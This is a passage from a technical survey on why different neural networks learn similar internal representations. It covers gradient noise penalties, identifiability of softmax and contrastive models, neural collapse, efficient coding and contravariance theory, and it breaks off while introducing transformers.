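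The penalty comes from the difference between a step and a smooth path. Let L be the loss, g its gradient and η the step size. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by −ηg. A smooth path that follows the gradient for a time η moves by

−ηg + (η²/2)Hg

plus smaller terms, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The second term appears because the gradient changes along the path, which a single step ignores. To describe the step with a smooth path, we therefore need a slightly different loss whose gradient cancels this term. Adding (η/4)‖g‖² to L does so, since its gradient is (η/2)Hg. Averaging over batches gives

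L + (η/4) × the average squared size of the batch gradient.

At a global optimum, the gradient averaged over all the data is zero. But if the labels contain random noise, the gradients for individual examples are not all zero, and their size varies between optima. If there were no noise and the network fitted every example perfectly, all these gradients would be zero, and the penalty that depends on them would be the same at every optimum.

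Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, work through the simplest case. A network with one weight in each layer has to reproduce a single number, so every solution with w₂w₁ = 1 is optimal. If the inputs and the label noise both have variance 1, the average squared gradient for one example is

4(w₁² + 1/w₁²).

This is 8 at w₁ = 1 and 17 at w₁ = 2. In their simulations, SGD quickly reached the curve w₂w₁ = 1 and then drifted slowly along it until both weights were close to 1 or both were close to −1.

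For a two-layer linear network of any size, the corresponding quantity at an optimum is

4(E‖x‖² · E‖W₂ᵀε‖² + E‖ε‖² · E‖h‖²),

where ε is the label noise, h is the hidden vector and E denotes an average. If the noise is equally strong in all output directions, this is a weighted sum of the squared readout weights and the squared hidden activations. Minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise the same two quantities, and the weighting affects only the overall scale. SGD's penalty thus favours the geometry that Braun and colleagues found to be most robust to noise in the weights. In the first example of this section, with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, inserting T would make the penalty about 51 times larger.

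### Why the penalty produces agreement

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* models two deep linear networks that can differ in depth, and in width as long as both are wide enough to compute the target function. Each network receives the inputs through its own invertible matrix, a stand-in for photographs and captions of the same events. Further fixed matrices before and after the trainable layers represent other parts of a larger network. The labels are y = Vx + ε, where the noise ε is independent of x and affects every output direction. The theorem states that if each network is at a global optimum with the lowest gradient penalty among its global optima, every hidden layer of one is perfectly aligned with every hidden layer of the other.

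The proof starts by moving between optima. Multiply the weights into a hidden unit by e^λ and the weights out of it by e^(−λ), which leaves the function unchanged. The gradients of the incoming weights shrink by a factor of e^λ, while those of the outgoing weights grow by the same factor. If their average squared sizes were originally a and b, their contribution to the penalty becomes

a e^(−2λ) + b e^(2λ).

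This has a single minimum, where the two terms are equal. In the proof, applying the same reasoning to mixtures of units gives a full matrix equation that balances the gradients on either side of each hidden layer.

The gradient of a weight matrix is the product of the layer's input and the error signal that comes back from the output. At a global optimum, the only remaining error is the label noise. Since this noise is independent of the input, the two factors can be averaged separately. Under the balance condition, the covariance of the hidden activations must then be proportional to the covariance of the error signals that reach them.

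Finally, combine everything before the hidden layer into a matrix P and everything after it into a matrix Q, so that h = Px and the output is Qh. An optimal network that minimises the penalty must satisfy

QP = V and PΣₓPᵀ ∝ QᵀΣ_εQ,

where Σₓ and Σ_ε are the covariances of the original inputs and the noise. These equations determine h up to a rotation and an overall scale. They contain only the target function and the two covariances, so the depth of the network, the position of the layer and all the fixed matrices have dropped out.

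This result is stronger than the Platonic hypothesis requires, and unrealistic in one respect. If every hidden layer has the same geometry, the middle layers only rotate and rescale their inputs. But practical networks usually transform their inputs gradually, over many layers.

Ziyin and colleagues trained two six-layer networks on handwritten digits, passing the images for one network through a random matrix first. They report perfect alignment between every pair of hidden layers, both in linear networks and in networks with tanh, a smooth nonlinearity. They trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size separately, whereas the theorem assumes a common step size. This suggests that the alignment extends beyond the theorem's assumptions, but the experiment doesn't test the proposed mechanism in isolation.

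The theorem also doesn't prove that SGD reaches the solution with the smallest penalty. Arditi and colleagues tested this by training a two-layer network to reproduce 16 numbers. When the labels were equally noisy, the first layer ended up close to a pure rotation or reflection from each of 16 random starts, as the theory predicts. With unequal noise, the theory predicts that the first layer should stretch each direction by the fourth root of its noise variance, so an output with 16 times the noise variance of another would have a hidden direction twice as long. The trained networks followed this rule closely. The test with equal noise took two million steps, so training on larger problems may stop before the penalty has had its full effect.

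### What breaks the agreement

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* lists six conditions that can break perfect alignment: weight decay (which penalises large weights), infinitely small steps, transformed labels, saddle points, different data and instability during training.

In gradient flow, an idealisation of training with infinitely small steps, the gradient penalty disappears. The difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ stays constant throughout training, so the final representation depends on the starting weights. For example, a two-layer network can be trained to reproduce two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, starting with W₂ = 0. If W₁ starts as the identity, the hidden layer becomes (1.27x₁, 1.27x₂). If W₁ initially doubles the first input and leaves the second unchanged, the hidden layer becomes (2.06x₁, 1.27x₂). Both networks compute the right function, but rotating and uniformly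 rescaling one hidden layer cannot turn it into the other.

Changing the form of the labels changes the solution that the penalty selects, although changing the form of the inputs does not. Suppose two networks learn the same task from labels with equal noise, and one network's first label is then doubled, as if its unit of measurement had changed. That network's hidden layer becomes (2x₁, x₂) up to rotation and scale, while the other network keeps (x₁, x₂). The paper presents this as a theoretical prediction that has not yet been tested experimentally.

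A network can also stop at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss isn't minimal. In deep linear networks, solutions at saddle points have learned only some of the directions in the target function, so their hidden layers lack the rest. The hidden layers of two networks must also differ if each network receives some information that the other lacks and its labels depend on that information.

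Instability can prevent SGD from reaching the solution with the smallest gradient penalty. Gradient descent with step size η generally becomes unstable if the curvature of the loss exceeds about 2/η in any direction. Depending on the data, the curvature at that solution can be much higher than this limit. During training, the curvature then stays near the limit, a regime known as the edge of stability, and SGD doesn't reach the solution.

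Another demanding assumption in the proof is that the errors at the optimum are independent of the inputs. If the correct answer is a nonlinear function of the input, a linear network will make larger errors on some inputs than on others. The averages then no longer separate, so perfect alignment is not guaranteed. The same problem can arise in classification, where some photographs are more ambiguous than others.

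Arditi and colleagues found that even the way a network's weights are parameterized can change the representation it learns. They used residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input, so the network computes (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x. They replaced each W with a product AB of two trainable matrices. This doesn't change the set of functions the network can compute, but it makes the gradient with respect to A proportional to B, and the gradient with respect to B proportional to A. The gradient penalty is therefore zero when all the weights are zero. SGD drove the products to zero, which left the hidden layer as an exact copy of the input. With unequal label noise, the original version had instead stretched some directions more than others. The two versions' representations therefore differed by more than a rotation, even though the task, data and training method were the same.

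### Two results about weight decay

Two of these analyses find different effects of weight decay because they make different assumptions about the networks' inputs. Braun and colleagues compare networks that receive the same inputs, and find that minimising the squared weights makes the hidden geometry unique. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* compares networks that receive differently transformed inputs, and finds that weight decay destroys alignment.

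Suppose network A receives (x₁, x₂), network B receives (4x₁, x₂), and both must output (x₁, x₂). Network B has to divide its first input by 4. Halving it in each of the two layers minimizes the weight norm, since weights of 1/4 in one layer and 1 in the other would have a larger sum of squares. B's hidden layer is therefore (2x₁, x₂) and A's is (x₁, x₂), both up to rotation. Braun and colleagues prove that every minimum-weight-norm network trained on B's inputs has the same hidden representation as B, up to rotation. None of these networks will be perfectly aligned with A.

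The gradient penalty avoids this disagreement because it depends on the hidden activations and the readout weights, not on the size of the first-layer weights needed to produce those activations. Both networks can therefore use (x₁, x₂). Whitening the inputs before training would also remove the disagreement under weight decay, because two whitened versions of the same inputs differ only by a rotation or reflection.

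Under weight decay, the representation also depends on the network's depth. For a simple class of target functions V and with identical inputs, the i-th layer of a D-layer network represents x as V^(i/D)x, up to a rotation. Suppose V multiplies x₁ by 16 and leaves x₂ unchanged. The hidden layer of a two-layer network is (4x₁, x₂), but the first hidden layer of a four-layer network is (2x₁, x₂). The four-layer network's second hidden layer matches the two-layer network's hidden layer, since both are halfway through their networks.

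Ziyin and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay on pairs of two-layer networks, one of which received transformed inputs. Alignment disappeared when weight decay was strong, with both SGD and Adam, and did not depend on the batch size. Practical training often combines weight decay with noisy gradients, so neither analysis on its own describes the result. For ReLU networks, Ziyin and colleagues prove that any minimum of the combined loss satisfies

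η(Gᵢ − Gⱼ) = 4γ(‖Wᵢ‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖²)

for every pair of layers i and j, where Gᵢ is the average squared size of the batch gradient for layer i and γ is the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, the gradients must balance across layers. As γ grows relative to η, the weights must balance instead, and the hidden layer depends more on how the network's inputs are encoded.

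## When is the optimal representation unique up to a simple transformation?

In a deep linear network, later layers can undo almost any change to a hidden layer, so two networks with the same outputs can have very different representations. Other training problems constrain the representation much more. For softmax prediction, contrastive learning, classification with weight decay and energy-efficient coding, theorems show that under certain conditions the exact optima are the same up to a linear map, a rotation or even just a reordering of units.

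### Linear identifiability

Most language models and image classifiers end in the same way. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x), its final representation or embedding. It also stores a vector g(y), the unembedding, for each possible answer y. The probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. This formula is called the softmax, and the inner products f(x)·g(y) are the logits.

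Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such models always give the same probabilities, an invertible linear map turns one model's f into the other's, so f is identifiable up to a linear map.

The proof is short. Let f′ and g′ belong to the second model, and pick a reference answer y₀. If we divide the probability of y by that of y₀, the denominators cancel. Taking logarithms then gives

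f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Suppose both representations have d units. Take d answers other than y₀ and make their difference vectors the columns of two d-by-d matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input, and if both matrices are invertible,

f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The same A works for every input because x doesn't appear in it. The diversity condition is that L and L′ are invertible, which requires at least d + 1 possible answers. Each difference vector measures f(x) along one direction, and d independent measurements determine f(x). The task vectors in the planes example worked the same way.

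The map A can still change which inputs are neighbours, as the matrix T did in the two-layer linear network, because the unembeddings can compensate for A.

The theorem covers classifiers because g(y) is the row of final-layer weights for class y. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far, y is the next token (a word or part of one), and the unembeddings form a lookup table. Roeder and colleagues show that BERT, which fills in missing words, has the same form.

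Language models usually have enough possible answers to meet the diversity condition, since their vocabulary is typically much larger than their width, as *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) notes. Many classifiers have too few classes to meet it. With ten classes, the difference vectors span at most nine directions, so the outputs leave at least 503 directions of a 512-unit final layer undetermined.

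The argument also applies only to the final representation, because it relies on the logits being linear in f(x). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes the same restriction. Earlier layers affect the logits through further nonlinear layers. For the earlier layers, *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves only approximate uniqueness, provided that the later layers don't distort distances too much.

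Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using CCA on the leading principal components of each layer. The last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than the three earlier layers tested. This fits the theorem, although these models have different widths and haven't reached an exact optimum. In a simulation built to meet all the theorem's conditions, with 18 classes and a two-unit final representation, the representations of two networks became almost perfectly linearly related after about 4,000 training steps.

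A researcher can remove most of the remaining freedom after training. Whitening two linearly related representations leaves only a rotation or reflection between them. Nelson and colleagues then use independent component analysis to look for axes that make the activations as statistically independent as possible. If the data have distinct axes of this kind, the representations can differ only in the order and signs of those axes.

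### Models of different widths

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models with different numbers of units and to models that fail the diversity condition. It begins with the parts of f(x) that don't affect the output.

Suppose a model with two units has three tokens, with unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Subtracting the first unembedding from the other two gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the probabilities depend only on the second unit. Another model could add any function of the input to the first unit, such as a rapidly oscillating wave, and still make identical predictions, even though no linear map relates the two representations.

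In general, the part of f(x) that matters for prediction lies in the space obtained by projecting the span of the unembedding differences onto the span of the embeddings. The dimension of this space is the model's effective complexity. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models with the same output distribution must have equal effective complexity, and that an invertible linear map relates the parts that matter. If a model with 1,000 units and one with 2,000 make identical predictions, both have an effective complexity of at most 1,000. The theorem doesn't constrain the rest of the larger model's representation.

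If both models have the same width d, only one of them needs to satisfy the diversity condition. That model's table of logit differences then has rank d, and the other model can reproduce the table only if its vectors also span all d dimensions. The theorem also determines the unembeddings up to a linear map, but only after subtracting a reference token's unembedding from each, because adding the same vector to every g(y) doesn't change the probabilities.

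Some linear properties therefore hold either in all models with a given output distribution or in none. For example, a linear function of a text's embedding might predict how the model would answer if asked whether the text is in English. If the relevant directions lie in the part of the embedding space that affects predictions, then every model with the same output distribution must have such a linear function.

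Trained language models seem to be more alike than this theorem requires. For example, when researchers plot the directions of greatest variance, they often find that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is roughly parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest". Large distortions in the unconstrained directions would dominate these plots and hide the pattern, so Marconato and colleagues conclude that the distortions must be small in practice, perhaps because the models satisfy the diversity condition or because training favours certain solutions.

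The theorems apply to models with exactly equal output distributions, but two optimal models may have different ones. A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so it can't exactly match text in which some continuations never occur. A model's width also limits the distributions it can express (the softmax bottleneck), so models of different widths may have different best distributions. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that nearly equal distributions, as measured by a small KL divergence, don't guarantee similar representations.

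### Contrastive learning and pointwise mutual information

Contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish pairs of observations that occur together from pairs that don't. Let P(a, b) be the probability that observations a and b occur close together in time, and P(a) the overall probability of a. Positive pairs come from P(a, b). In negative pairs, the two observations are drawn independently, so their probability is P(a)P(b). A fraction π of the training pairs are positive.

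The network scores a pair by the inner product s = f(a)·f(b), and converts this into a probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the pair is positive. The pair's contribution to the average loss is

−u log σ(s) − v log(1 − σ(s)),

where u = πP(a, b) and v = (1 − π)P(a)P(b). This is lowest when σ(s) = u/(u + v), which means s = log(u/v). The best inner products are therefore

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + log [π/(1 − π)].

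The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is positive when a and b occur together more often than by chance. The second term is the same for all pairs. Huh and colleagues show that a common alternative, in which the network has to pick the true partner from several candidates, also gives PMI plus a constant, up to a change of scale.

A table of inner products determines the vectors up to a rotation or reflection. The constant makes no difference to distances, because

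‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2f(a)·f(b),

where it cancels. Two networks that reach this optimum with different fractions of positive pairs therefore still agree on every distance.

However, there may be no vectors with the required inner products. Consider a world with two equally common events, in which neighbouring observations show the same event 80% of the time. The PMI is log 1.6 = 0.47 for matching events and log 0.4 = −0.92 for different ones. If half the training pairs are positive, the constant is zero, and the two events' vectors would each need a squared length of 0.47 and an inner product of −0.92. This is impossible because vectors of that length can't have an inner product below −0.47. If five ninths of the pairs are positive, the constant is log 1.25, and the required values become 0.69 and −0.69, which a single unit can produce with activations of 0.83 and −0.83.

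Huh and colleagues prove that an exact solution is possible for some constant if each observation recurs near itself often enough and different observations all occur together at nearly the same rate, which is no higher than chance. They acknowledge that this condition is somewhat strict. It also excludes pairs that never occur together, because their PMI would be minus infinity.

To extend the argument from one type of data to another, suppose every event has exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events share either. Two photographs then occur together as often as the events they show, and so do the corresponding captions. The PMI tables for photographs and captions are therefore identical, so if exact solutions exist, networks trained on either one alone must learn the same distances.

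This fails when observation loses information. Suppose red and green apples are equally common and both get the caption "apple". A network trained on photographs can represent them separately, but one trained on captions has to give them the same vector. Merging them also changes their similarities to other objects. If red apples appear near strawberries at twice the chance rate and green apples at half the chance rate, their PMIs with strawberries are 0.69 and −0.69. The merged "apple" appears near strawberries at the average of those rates, 1.25 times chance, so its PMI is log 1.25, or 0.22.

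Random variation between observations is less of a problem if each observation still reveals the event. For example, one event could produce many different photographs. If the variation in each photograph is independent of the variation in the others, the probabilities of that variation cancel in the PMI, and all photographs of the same event get the same vector at the optimum.

Huh and colleagues tested the prediction on colours. They counted how often pixel colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, calculated the PMI, and arranged the colours in three dimensions to match it. They did the same with the distances between sentences about 20 colour words in two language models. Both arrangements roughly reproduced how people perceive colour similarity. However, the image side used counts rather than a trained vision network, so the comparison tests whether images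 and text contain similar statistics, not whether two networks learn them.

### Neural collapse

Classifiers with few classes often fail the diversity condition, but weight decay can supply the missing constraints. Continuing to train a classifier after it fits its training data tends to produce a pattern called neural collapse. The final representations of all examples in a class converge to a single point, the class mean. Measured from their overall average, the class means are equally long and equally far apart, and each class's readout weights point in the same direction as its mean.

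To explain neural collapse, *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) proposed ignoring how the network computes its final representation. Its model treats the vector for each training example as a free variable, assuming that a large enough network can produce any vectors. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) studied this model with cross-entropy loss and penalties on the squares of the representations and the readout weights. It proved that if every class has the same number of examples, every global optimum shows neural collapse.

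The class means then form a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle to more dimensions. Scale the K class means to length 1, and let c be the cosine between any two. Since they sum to zero,

0 = ‖sum of the means‖² = K + K(K − 1)c, so c = −1/(K − 1).

For four classes the cosine is −1/3 and the angle is about 109.5°, the same as between lines from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to any two of its corners. For ten classes the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96.4°. No arrangement separates every pair by a larger angle, because the squared length of the sum of the unit vectors can't be negative. A simplex with K corners, one for each class, needs K − 1 dimensions. Zhu and colleagues state their result for representations with at least K units.

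We can see why the simplex is optimal from the matrix of logits, Z = WH, where W contains the readout weights and H the representations. Among all W and H that produce a given Z, the smallest penalty is proportional to the sum of Z's singular values. This sum and the cross-entropy are both convex in Z, so the total loss at the average of two matrices is at most the average of their losses. Relabelling the classes or swapping examples within a class doesn't change the loss. Averaging an optimal matrix over all such changes therefore gives another optimal matrix, which is symmetric across classes and has identical logits for all examples in a class.

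With one column per class, this table has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Adding a constant to all the logits for an example doesn't affect its probabilities, so the penalty favours the constant that makes each column sum to zero. The cheapest way to produce the table then gives

HᵀH ∝ I − J/K,

where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. The diagonal entries are proportional to 1 − 1/K and the others to −1/K. Their ratio is −1/(K − 1), the cosine of the simplex.

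The optimum is unique up to rotation and reflection, and the strength of the penalties determines its size. Without the penalties, this model would have no optimum, because making the logits larger would always reduce the loss. Zhu and colleagues also prove that every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle with a direction that lowers the loss, so the model has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. In an experiment, they fixed the readout weights of a ResNet-18 image classifier to a simplex and reduced its final representation to one unit per class. This cut memory use by more than 20% without reducing performance.

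This kind of agreement only weakly supports the Platonic representation hypothesis. The representations lose all information about differences within a class, and a cat is exactly as far from a dog as from a truck. The simplex reflects the list of labels, not the similarities between things in the world. The theorem also applies only to the training examples, because it treats their representations as free vectors and doesn't describe how a network would represent a new photograph.

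Later work replaces the free vectors with actual networks. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves collapse for wide networks, and *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) analyses it in the mean-field regime, an idealisation of very wide networks.

### When individual units are unique

All the optima so far can be rotated, which changes what individual units respond to. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, show when this freedom disappears too. They study networks that have to encode information while using as little energy as possible, a common way to model the brain. A simple version is to minimise

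average of ‖z‖² + λ‖W‖²

over representations z and readout weights W, where Wz must equal the target y and no activation may be negative. Biological firing rates and the outputs of ReLU units both satisfy the last condition.

This problem isn't convex as written. Suppose two units carry the targets y₁ and y₂. Swapping the units, along with their readout weights, gives another solution with the same objective value. But averaging the two solutions makes both outputs equal to (y₁ + y₂)/2, so they no longer match their targets.

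The problem becomes convex if we describe the representation by the table Q of inner products between the vectors for every pair of inputs. Swapping units doesn't change Q, so the two solutions are now the same point. If Z and Y have one column per input, Q = ZᵀZ and the total cost is

Tr(Q)/N + λ Tr(YᵀY Q⁺),

where N is the number of inputs, Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which generalises the inverse. Dorrell and colleagues prove that both terms are convex in Q. They also show that the tables satisfying the two constraints form a convex set, provided there are more units than inputs.

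Every local optimum in Q is therefore a global optimum. Convexity allows a continuous range of equally good tables, but not separate clusters of them. Some problems have only one best table. If negative activations are allowed, for example, the best Q is proportional to (YᵀY)^½, the geometry Braun and colleagues found for minimum-representation-norm solutions.

Once Q is fixed, any two optimal representations with the same number of units differ only by a rotation or reflection that keeps every activation non-negative. Suppose two units have activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) for four inputs. A rotation by 10 degrees isn't allowed because it moves (0, 1) to about (−0.17, 0.98). The only allowed change is to swap the units. If the activations were (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), the same rotation would leave them all positive, so the responses of individual units wouldn't be unique.

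Dorrell and colleagues give a sufficient condition, for any number of units, for every optimal representation to contain the same units in some order. The condition is that the smallest convex region containing all the activation vectors encloses one of a certain family of ellipsoids centred on the average activation, and that the boundaries of the region and the ellipsoid meet only along the unit axes. Roughly, the units' responses have to differ enough that the activations fill out the corners of a box.

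Dorrell and colleagues apply this condition to grid cells, brain cells that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. These cells form groups with different spacings. For two cells from different groups, the condition holds unless one group's spatial frequency is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. They argue that this explains why each group has its own cells instead of sharing cells that respond to a mixture.

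The convex formulation also predicts when two types of unit should encode a single quantity. In the retina, some cells respond to increases in light and others to decreases. For a non-negative signal I, the theory predicts that one type is enough when

probability that I = 0 > (average of I)² / (average of I²).

If the signal is zero with probability q and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold is q = 3/7, or about 43%. Below that threshold, using both types saves energy. The optimal population contains copies of the same response curves at different strengths, so the theory determines the types of response but not how many units share each type.

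Finding the best table can still be hard. Checking whether a given Q can come from non-negative activations is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and checking the condition for unique units is often NP-hard too. The requirement of more units than inputs is also unrealistic for networks trained on large datasets, although the result still holds if the unrestricted optimum needs only a few units.

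### What removes the freedom

In all four cases, the optimum determines a table of inner products, and the representation can still change in ways that preserve that table. A softmax model's outputs fix only the products between embeddings and unembeddings, so a linear map of one can compensate for a linear map of the other. Contrastive learning fixes the products of the representations with one another, which leaves only rotations and reflections. In neural collapse and efficient coding, the outputs alone would allow more freedom, but the penalties also fix these products. Requiring activations to be nonnegative can rule out rotations as well. Uniqueness thus requires either outputs varied enough to depend on every direction of the representation or a penalty on using the directions that don't affect the outputs.

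## Do harder tasks leave fewer possible representations?

The uniqueness theorems for softmax models, contrastive learning, classification and efficient coding each cover one kind of training problem. A more general idea, the contravariance principle, is that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has and the more alike they are. Cao and Yamins (2021) proposed it in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* to explain why networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs, without any brain recordings, predict the activity of neurons in several visual areas of the monkey brain. They argue that this would be a remarkable coincidence unless object recognition is so demanding that any system that does it well must work in a similar way.

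They compare sorting photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, with telling two geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background. A network could do the second task by counting corners, measuring area or checking a few well-chosen pixels, but most of these methods would be useless for ImageNet.

Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. The solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B, so there can't be more of them. They acknowledge that this makes the principle a tautology. The definition can't rank most pairs of tasks, such as recognising faces and recognising speech, because some solutions to each task don't solve the other. It also provides no way to measure the size of a solution set. A subset can be as spread out as the set that contains it if the extra constraints remove only the solutions in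 the middle.

They don't claim that any task has a unique solution, and they expect similarity only in features that matter for the task. They advise studying demanding, natural tasks rather than simplified ones, using networks just large enough for the demanding tasks.

### Counting the units a task needs

*Contravariance Theory*, which Yamins wrote with Aran Nayebi, gives the principle a mathematical form. It compares two networks, A and B. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a nonlinear function to each result. This function is either ReLU or softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth version of ReLU. The theory treats the values just before the nonlinear function, called preactivations, as the representation.

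Two layers, A and B, are weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) turns A's preactivations into B's for every input without losing information. They are strongly aligned if each unit in A has its own partner in B with the same preactivation. For ReLU, the paired preactivations may differ by a nonzero factor.

The next step in the theory is to count the units whose nonlinearity matters. A ReLU unit is used if its preactivation crosses zero on the task's inputs and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight. If the preactivation never crosses zero, the network doesn't need the nonlinearity, because the ReLU either changes nothing (when the preactivation is always positive) or outputs only zeros (when it is always negative).

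The difficulty of a task for a layer is m(ε), the smallest number of used units in that layer with which the architecture can reach a loss of at most ε. It depends on the architecture as well as the task. m(ε) never falls as ε decreases, so getting closer to the optimum may require more used units.

### Why an affine map can't hide a kink

Suppose one layer of network A has preactivations z₁ and z₂, and the pair (z₁, z₂) covers the whole plane as the input varies. If a layer of network B has preactivations z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, the two layers are weakly but not strongly aligned.

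As z₁ increases from −2 to 2 with z₂ fixed at 1, one ReLU in A switches on at z₁ = 0, so the preactivations of the next layer change slope there. In B, one ReLU switches on at z₁ = −1 and the other at z₁ = 1. An affine map applied to A's next layer can change the size of the jump in slope, but it can't move the jump or remove it without losing information. The next layers of A and B therefore can't be weakly aligned.

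If two networks, A and B, are weakly aligned at both layers, their kinks must therefore be in the same places. Each used unit in A has a kink along the flat boundary where its preactivation is zero, and some unit in B must have a kink along the same boundary. Two affine functions that are zero on the same boundary differ only by a constant factor, so the two units match. The proof assumes that no two used units in the same network share a boundary.

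If A reaches a loss of at most ε, the share of its units that have a partner in B is at least

m(ε) / d,

where d is the width of A's layer. If the task needs 400 used units in a layer of 512, at least 78% of the units must match. If it needs only 50, the theorem guarantees about 10%.

Along a typical line through the space of preactivations, each softplus unit that varies adds a smooth bump of curvature rather than a kink, and steeper units add narrower bumps. Each network's bumps must add up to the same curve. The proof takes the Fourier transform of both sums. The narrowest bumps dominate at high frequencies, so the proof matches those first, subtracts them, and repeats this with the next narrowest.

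These results explain how a network can have privileged axes, which are directions in representation space that matter to the computation and can't be rotated freely. In a deep linear network, the next layer can undo any rotation of the representation, but this is no longer true when the network actually uses a nonlinearity.

Strong alignment still doesn't determine the distances between inputs. Matching ReLU units can have different scales, and one network can contain several copies of a unit. For example, replacing a unit with four copies, each with a quarter of its outgoing weight, leaves the network's function unchanged but doubles the distance between any two inputs that differ only in that unit. Two strongly aligned networks can therefore have a low CKA score. Yamins and Nayebi build on the work of Theiss and colleagues to separate the geometry that the task determines from the geometry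 that rescaling and copying units add.

### From the last layer back to the first

The kink argument assumes weak alignment at two neighbouring layers, while a second set of theorems assumes it only at the last layer being compared. Two networks that compute the same function agree at their outputs, so these theorems are directly relevant to whether an optimal function determines a single representation.

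The preactivations of the last layer are a sum over the units in the layer before. If an affine map makes the last layers of A and B equal, then after applying it to A we have

b + Σ vⱼ φ(gⱼ(x)) = b′ + Σ v′ᵢ φ(g′ᵢ(x)),

where φ is the nonlinear function, gⱼ(x) is the preactivation of unit j for the original input x, and vⱼ contains the unit's outgoing weights. If the two sums must contain the same terms, then the earlier layers match unit by unit.

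Without further conditions, two ReLU networks can compute the same function with different representations. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, a pair of ReLU units can pass a number through unchanged, and two networks could contain such pairs in different places. The theorems exclude this by requiring minimal layers. In a minimal layer, every unit is used, no unit duplicates another, and no group of units combines into an affine function. Each ReLU unit must also have a stretch of boundary in input space where it alone switches on or off. These conditions rule out the added, duplicated and cancelling units that Theiss and colleagues used to change a network's geometry while preserving its function.

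The slope of the sum jumps at a unit's private stretch of boundary, so exactly one unit in the other network must have the same stretch. One stretch isn't enough to identify the whole unit, because earlier layers make gⱼ a function with many linear pieces. For ReLU networks, the theorem also assumes that several stretches together determine gⱼ, and that all the stretches of one unit in A match stretches of a single unit in B. The units are then the same up to positive scale factors. The argument repeats from this layer, moving back through the network one layer at a time. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". It also works for networks of different depths if we can pair up their layers, and for different widths if the extra units are redundant.

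The conditions can fail for some special weights. One such case for softplus comes from the factorisation

1 + Z³ = (1 + Z)(1 − Z + Z²).

Setting Z = eᵍ shows that the softplus of 3g equals the softplus of g plus another term. A unit with preactivation 3g can therefore share part of the signature used in the proof to identify a unit with preactivation g. This requires an exact whole-number ratio, which almost any small change to the weights would destroy. The theory shows that exceptions have measure zero among minimal networks, provided that each type of network includes at least one example that meets the conditions. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would then have zero probability of being an exception.

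### When agreement is only approximate

Trained networks don't align perfectly, so the theory also has approximate versions. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the root-mean-square errors of the affine maps at two neighbouring layers. Score each pair of units by how closely their preactivations agree, with 1 for a perfect match, and count a unit as matched if its score is at least θ. The share of matched units is then at least

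m(ε)/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d),

where W contains B's weights between the two layers. The constant κ is positive and depends on θ and on the family of networks under comparison.

If both errors shrink to zero during training and the weights stay bounded, every unit the task requires has a match after a finite amount of training. The number of unmatched units is a whole number, so it must be zero once its upper bound falls below one. The proof shows that κ is positive but not how large it is.

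For zippering in minimal ReLU networks, with preactivations scaled to a root-mean-square size of 1, the share of matched units in a layer is at least

1 − e²L² / ((1 − θ)²d),

where e is the error at the last layer and L bounds how much that error can grow on its way back. L is a product with one factor for each layer crossed. A layer's factor is large if some change to its units barely affects its output, because a small output error could then hide a large difference in the units. The bound holds only if the error remains small enough at every step.

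Suppose the layer has 1,000 units, θ is 0.9, and the error passes back through ten layers. If each factor is 1.1, an error of 0.38 at the last layer still guarantees that 90% of the units match. If each factor is 3, the same guarantee needs an error below about 0.00002. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated these factors for any standard architecture, so we don't know whether the bound is useful for real networks. The bound also depends on the error in the last layer, which isn't necessarily small when the excess loss is small.

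### Where transformers have privileged units

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are more complicated. Each block contains an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has a hidden layer of nonlinear units. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream.

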